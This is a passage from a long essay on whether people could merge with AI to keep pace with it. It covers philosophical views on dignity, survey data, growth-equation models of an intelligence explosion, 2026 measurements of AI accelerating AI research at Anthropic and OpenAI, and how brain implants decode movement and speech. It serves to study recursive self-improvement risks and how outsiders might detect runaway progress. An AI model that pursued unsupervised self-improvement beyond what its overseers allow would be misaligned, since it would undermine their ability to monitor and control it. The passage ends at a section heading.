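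The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 2005 that enhanced and unenhanced people could both have dignity. Societies have extended rights to groups they once excluded without cancelling anyone else's. Bostrom's reply deals with the moral question better than the political one. Equality is easier to defend when no group can overpower the others or do without them, and an elite merged with machines might be able to do both.

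Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, worries instead about who makes the choice. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that a child whose parents selected their genes may grow up unable to see themselves as the author of their own life, because the parents wrote part of it. The child can also never make such a choice for the parents. Critics answer that parents also shape children by bringing them up. Habermas thinks upbringing is different because the child can later challenge what the parents taught them.

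The argument has little force against an adult who freely chooses an implant. It applies much better to children whose parents choose for them, and it may also apply to adults if the manufacturer can alter the device after surgery. Habermas was writing about genetics, but his principle seems to apply more strongly to such a device, because a company could keep rewriting the software in someone's head for as long as they lived, whereas an edited gene stays as it is.

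The Catholic Church goes further and denies that people need to keep up at all. In the note *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments describe AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, because human understanding belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships. They hold that a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or achievements. If so, people keep their full worth even when a machine outperforms them at everything. On this view, Chalmers misjudged where significance comes from when he feared that living as the machines' inferiors would make human lives much less significant.

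An atheist will not accept the premise but can reach a similar conclusion without it, because hardly anyone thinks a slow learner matters less than a quick one. But the argument doesn't protect anybody. Having dignity doesn't make others respect it, as the history of slavery shows, and an AI with no regard for people wouldn't treat them any more carefully because they were made in God's image. Dignity gives people a reason not to merge with machines merely in order to matter. Those who want to merge in order to survive need a different answer, which supporters of a ban offer.

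### What the public wants

The Statement's signatories made public support a condition for going ahead. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, however, and its 64 per cent figure combines people who would wait with people who would never agree. It is also easy to ask for proof of safety when the question mentions no drawback to waiting. Even so, 5 per cent is far from strong support.

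Americans were nearly as wary of brain implants for healthy people. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults about computer chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent would not want such an implant themselves, and 20 per cent would. Respondents were much more positive about medical use, with 77 per cent in favour of using implants to help paralysed people move. The survey predates Neuralink's first patient, so opinions may have shifted.

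## How fast self-improving AI could advance in theory

How fast AI could improve itself affects whether merging would come too late and whether society would have time to adapt. Researchers now use equations from the economics of growth to study two questions that Good left open: how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. The equations show what would have to be true for progress to keep accelerating, but they can't give a date for a singularity.

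### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that is common in recent work:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI on some numerical scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the initial pace and r is the returns to research effort. If r is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises along with A, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite.

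Suppose A starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed the same. Then k is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

| Returns | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| r = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| r = 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | No value: asymptote at about 2.9 years |

After one year the three cases are still close together. But when r is 1.5, A reaches 56 after 2.5 years and passes 1,000 before 2.8 years. A approaches infinity as time approaches 1/(k(r − 1)) years, which is about 1.4 years when r is 2 and more than 14 years when r is 1.1.

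Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model has stopped working, and he likewise takes the asymptote to mean that something the equation leaves out must take over before that date. The equation could still describe the time before then well, and A might rise a very long way during it.

### Where r comes from

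The usual derivation starts with a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find once people have made the easy discoveries. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth declines over time if β is above zero.

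AI changes this because better software lets the same computers do more research. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A now measures the efficiency of its software. The digital workforce L is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

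Each doubling of efficiency doubles the digital workforce. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the larger workforce alone would raise the growth rate by 52 per cent, while the harder ideas alone would lower it by 24 per cent. Together they raise it by 15 per cent, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.8, the growth rate would fall by 13 per cent with each doubling, and r would be 0.8. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone doesn't determine whether progress would run away.

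The value of λ for digital researchers is hard to guess. A million copies of one AI might share the same blind spots and try the same experiments. But the millionth copy is as able as the first, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates.

Many published estimates use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up, but an estimate of the ratio can't be used directly as the exponent in the growth equation.

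### Efficiency and capability

Ord points out that this derivation describes a labour explosion, in which the number of digital researchers grows rapidly but they get no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research institute GovAI, objects that if only the total amount of research labour counts, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

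Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing, so it rises when AI does them better as well as when it uses less computing.

Suppose AI becomes ever more efficient but never learns to do the last 10 per cent of tasks. If extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to ten times. Tadepalli assumes that it partly can, and with the paper's central value for this, the limit rises to about 370 times. Even then, progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

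Now suppose AI learns to do more of the tasks without becoming more efficient. The same computers have to cover more work, so each task gets less computing. The digital workforce hasn't grown, and a workforce of fixed size can't maintain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore needs progress in both efficiency and capability, and the slower of the two limits its speed. AI does not have to take over all research, so this condition is easier to meet than full automation. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. But the model covers only the computers that run the digital researchers. Research also needs computers for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of those could prevent an explosion even if efficiency and capability were both improving fast enough.

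### Why the length of each round matters

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

This could happen if A counted the digital researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at any given date. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

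To test any such equation, Ord adds up the time that A needs for each small step upwards. If f(A) is the speed of growth at level A, the time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the total is finite, A has an asymptote at t*. For A log A, the total is infinite, but only just. If speed were always a smooth function of A, this intermediate kind of growth would be a rare exception.

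It becomes the normal case once Ord takes into account that AI improves in rounds. A company has to design, train and test a system before the system can help with its successor. If this generation time is always six months, only six rounds fit into three years. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't become infinite. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

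An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. If digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

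Ord proves that, when AI improves in rounds, its capability A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and A rises without limit over the rounds. The size of each gain hardly matters. Even one point per round produces an asymptote if infinitely many rounds fit before some date, but if they don't fit, larger gains won't produce one.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes it a good researcher. Better training methods take months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. If generation times reached a minimum while each round still improved A by the same percentage, growth would speed up for a while and then settle into a very fast exponential. Later it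 would flatten out as AI approached a ceiling, which might be set by its training data or hardware long before it reached the limits of intelligence.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the cycle limits the speed. Burtsev models Yudkowsky's chain reaction with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. If this number is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next generation, even though research has become harder. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, an initial gain could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much money or computing a company added. The number can fall below 1 as research gets harder, which would end the amplification.

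Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether any of this was happening. Burtsev notes that money and staff can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices a change of pace. Improvements that spread between companies could also push the whole industry over the threshold while each firm remained below it. Ord adds that growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months would be faster than exponential but, if the pattern continued, would never reach an asymptote. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

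### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to the whole idea of sustained runaway growth. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI could approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous model of 1960 had it becoming infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers came to expect a peak of around 11 billion. Thorstad gives five reasons for expecting AI to slow down too:

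1. A claim of such extreme growth is implausible from the start, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies sustained Moore's law only by spending vastly more on it.
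3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power plants, and nobody can build those thousands of times faster overnight.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

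The evidence about research productivity is solid, and Thorstad is right that digital researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. But the growth equation already includes this difficulty as β. Discoveries in AI research might enlarge the workforce that makes the next ones, which did not happen in drug research or chip design. Thorstad has shown that β is well above zero, but to show that progress would fade, he would need to show that β is larger than λ.

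Thorstad's evidence for weak returns from hardware is mixed. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go gains were measured in Elo points, the standard player rating, which Ord explains is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in points is exponential growth in the odds. The same record is therefore linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another, and nobody has shown which scale, if either, measures intelligence. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasts, and the uncertainty about scale is as much a problem for people who predict explosive growth in intelligence as for Thorstad.

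Ord finds that an asymptote depends less on the scale used, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. One popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a system can complete, would become infinite if the system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it were still poor at everything else.

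### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He offers Alan Turing as evidence, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

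This is only one example, from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Even if the assumption held then, it might not hold after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that Chalmers equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. These are good objections to the evidence, but they don't show that the assumption is false.

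In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom models the speed of AI progress as the design effort put into AI divided by recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of improving it. If AI supplies the effort, effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, A. With constant recalcitrance, progress is then exponential. For faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/A, which gives dA/dt = kA², so r, the exponent on A, is 2. In his example, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen and becomes infinite at eighteen.

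Bostrom argues that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall. In support, he supposes that AI capacity had doubled every eighteen months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, while the effort spent on improving it stayed about the same. Thorstad's case is strongest against this argument, because effort on chips had risen enormously, which means they had become harder to improve. Doubling a system's capacity also doesn't necessarily double its intelligence.

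Bostrom's other reasons are that developers could speed up an emulated brain, give AI more to learn from or run it on better hardware. He also suggests that one clever insight, or a shift to more general reasoning, might be enough. Thorstad accepts that the first three would improve AI but sees no reason for the improvement to continue as far as superintelligence. He thinks the other two just restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Since he wrote, developers have made AI far more capable with more computing power and new training methods. That shows how far ordinary improvements can go, but much of the progress depended on human work and spending, so it isn't yet evidence that a loop of self-improvement could sustain itself.

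### A weaker hypothesis

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author, answers Thorstad and other critics by distinguishing two hypotheses about what follows once AI can contribute to AI research. The strong hypothesis, which Thorstad attacks, is that growth keeps accelerating for a long time. The weak hypothesis requires, roughly, only a burst of progress fast enough to matter for safety. Davidson and his co-author argue that the weak hypothesis has much better arguments behind it, faces weaker objections and is almost as worrying. They defend the strong hypothesis too, with evidence about progress in machine learning and their own growth model. The speaker in the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but also finds a short, dangerous burst credible.

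Ord gives an example of such a burst. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year. There would be no asymptote, and r could be below 1.

Most of Thorstad's objections have little force against a temporary speed-up. It is a much less extraordinary claim than growth by many orders of magnitude, so it needs less evidence. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The size of atoms limits how small chip components can get, but it doesn't prevent better software for existing chips. And if intelligence grows slowly relative to computing, that was already true during the recent period of progress, and ten years of that progress in one year would still be a great deal, however it is measured.

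Bottlenecks could prevent even a short burst. Any steps that people still had to do would limit the speed-up, as Amdahl's law implies, and a shortage of computing power might too. Suppose that half of past progress came from better software and half from more computers. If AI made software research ten times faster while companies added computers at the old rate, overall progress would be only about five and a half times faster. So the weak hypothesis is far from certain. Its defenders have to show that AI can do nearly all the steps and that software research won't stall for lack of computers to run tests on.

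If they are right, the weak hypothesis is enough to raise most of the political worries. If research became ten times faster, a company with a six-month lead would be ahead by five years of progress at the old pace, and its rivals might never catch up. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into a law in force. At ten times the speed, AI would make more than thirty years of progress at the old pace in that time. Ord also fears that AI would advance faster than research on how to make it safe, and that larger jumps between models would leave no time to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones.

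Thorstad partly answers this by arguing that without a strong singularity, people who predict catastrophe face three extra difficulties. Slower growth gives competitors time to stop any one AI from dominating the world. Less powerful systems may not be able to destroy humanity even if they try. And if the danger is further off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. The first difficulty shrinks if a short lead turns into a long one. The third doesn't apply to the weak hypothesis, because a smaller burst of progress could come as soon as a larger one, or sooner. But the second remains, since a fast burst might end well short of an AI that could overpower everyone.

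The argument for merging also depends on more than the weak hypothesis, because ten years of progress in one year might not produce superintelligence. Slower progress could still produce it eventually, but people would have longer to decide whether to merge with it, control it or not build it.

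## What has been measured about AI speeding up its own development

Even a short burst of rapid progress requires AI to do nearly all the steps of AI research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of that work AI already does for them, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster as a result. They are probably improving about twice as fast because of it. It is much harder to tell whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

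### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its working software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage at the start of 2025. The figure is a share of lines, and it is fairly conservative because the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. But counting lines does not measure their importance, since changing one line in the way a model learns may achieve more than adding ten thousand lines to a display.

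In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa suggests some reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It also makes people much faster at writing low-stakes code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, which may be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. An engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have done the work without AI, so the fixes made Anthropic's software more reliable without freeing four years of anyone's time for research.

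Kwa still thinks it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive as they would be without AI. In March, 130 of them estimated their own gain, and the median answer was four times as much output, which Anthropic suspects is too high. Even a true fourfold gain would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments also need computers. Kwa guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of around five times. Anthropic's own estimate was about forty times, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Depending on which estimate is right, a fourfold gain could mean that progress had already doubled or that it had barely changed.

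In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of research work as a whole, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of work with only this high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and none was at level 5.

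Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also doesn't measure how much time AI saves. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, AI cut that time to zero, and everything else went at the old pace, then by Amdahl's law the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with the rest too, so the real gain could be larger, but it can't be calculated from the index.

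Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a small training program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

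Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

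OpenAI's figures are similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been below the human one. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

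### Whether the models are improving faster

None of these figures shows that the models themselves are improving faster. The best evidence for that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks from mid-August, a small METR team studied the company's staffing, training runs and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

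The central figure comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Success on such tasks can be misleading. In one study in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

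METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution still came from assisting people. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If those estimates were even roughly right, most of the gain to individual researchers did not carry through to the finished model.

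Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

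It is also unclear whether Anthropic has made a single jump to a faster pace or is still accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models are consistent with one jump, when Mythos appeared, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. A few recent models are limited evidence for such a forecast, especially as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates the last three to between July and October.

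An earlier acceleration in AI progress shows why AI should not be given credit too quickly. METR also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a person would take. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months according to Chan and colleagues, or every four according to Anthropic. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code when this acceleration began, so people must have caused most of it at first.

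### What full automation would imply

Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, ask what would happen if AI did all the research. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a day of research takes an AI roughly 500,000 tokens, so the computers could run 20 million digital researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, provided that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

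Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on r, which Chan and colleagues define as the ratio λ/β. For estimates of r, they rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of past progress in three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for continued acceleration. But the estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas.

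Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then raise the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent progress. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

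The λ value of 1.40 looks suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. A likely explanation is that computing grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to people came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high. If λ were really 1 but the ratio λ/β were still right, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If the ratio is also too high, the speed-up might never come. Other errors could make r too low, since most estimates leave out better tools for the models to use and improvements developers make after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

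Even with r above 1, an automated laboratory might run short of computing power. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it could if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, but nobody knows the limits of this method.

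The supply of data is a bigger problem in some fields than in others. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts, and an agent doing AI research can often test a change in much the same way. In biology, an agent might have to wait for real-world results, which are slower and more expensive to get.

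There is less evidence about the remaining limits. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, but perhaps not by enough. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

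Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### What researchers and critics think

AI researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Most agreed that AI would get good at programming, then help with research, then do research by itself, but they disagreed about what would come after that and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the companies, who see newer models but also have more reason to believe in them.

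Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample may not represent the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 came through other participants and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The interviews also predate nearly all the company figures. One prediction has held up well. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. A year later, the strongest signs of acceleration at Anthropic came from models that the public could not use.

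Some critics read Anthropic's June figures as advertising. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

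Giansiracusa is right that the amount of code could multiply without making the next model any better. METR's later assessment is harder to dismiss because it measures what the models can do. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which a company that wanted only to create excitement would not do. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

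### How to tell steady progress from runaway progress

If the pace of AI progress doubles, AI may simply be a better tool, in which case progress will settle at the new pace, or it may have begun runaway self-improvement, in which case the pace will keep rising. On the average estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the first four doublings of software quality after full automation would take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, or about a year in total. At a steady pace they would take 18 months. Someone with good measurements could therefore tell the difference within about a year.

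Those measurements would have to include unreleased models and account for the timing of releases, because companies can seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often, as Epoch AI points out. They would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computers and staff. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but hasn't shown that progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing. To find out, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which the companies do not fully publish.

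The length of each round would be another sign. Anthropic's last three unreleased models finished training within about four months, but their training may have overlapped, so this does not show that each model helped build the next. If models built with their predecessors' help began to arrive every few weeks, each making a larger improvement than the last, it would be hard to argue that progress was merely steady. If every important gain still required a three-month training run, progress could be very fast without runaway acceleration.

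How much of the work people still do also matters. In a runaway, OpenAI's researchers would intervene less and less in long tasks, and agents would take over the planning, which agents now do little of. Anthropic already finds that its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If the backlog of unreviewed code keeps growing while new models improve no faster than before, the extra code is not speeding up progress.

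## Whether a brain link could let people keep pace with AI

AI developers can make their models faster, but people can't do the same with their own brains. Musk hopes to narrow the gap with a better connection between brains and AI. Implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor as quickly as an able-bodied person moves one with a mouse, and let others talk again through a computer. But no implant has yet let anyone put ideas into words faster than a healthy person can speak.

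### How a brain–computer interface works

Neuralink's N1 implant records through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgeon makes a small hole in the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and each electrode picks up spikes from the neurons closest to it.

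A program called a decoder then learns to infer intended movements from the spikes. The user tries to move a paralysed hand towards targets on a screen. The hand doesn't move, but the motor cortex still produces commands for it. The decoder uses the known position of each target to match patterns of spikes to intended directions. One neuron might fire faster when the user tries to move left, and another when they try to move up. Each neuron is unreliable by itself, but many together give a usable direction. The computer moves the cursor, and the user watches and corrects it.

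The software learns, and so does the user. Tesla Mag's dossier *Neuralink*, based on the company's publications, describes people who start by trying to move a hand and, after a few minutes, stop thinking about the hand.

The signals also change over time, partly because the electrodes shift, so a decoder can become less accurate within days. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings, mostly unlabelled, to find patterns that stay stable as the raw signals drift. For some users this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers moved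 a model from one participant to another, changed 1 per cent of it, and got better results than the second participant's existing decoder. Brains may therefore have enough in common for new users to need much less training.

Speech decoding uses the same method on a different part of the cortex. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) explains how it works for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. His implant records from the areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the phonemes into words, which a computer speaks in a synthetic version of his own voice. To train the software, he said sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, then said them only in his mind. The implant picks up his brain's instructions for saying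 the words, which his brain produces only after he has decided what to say.

### Why writing into the brain is harder

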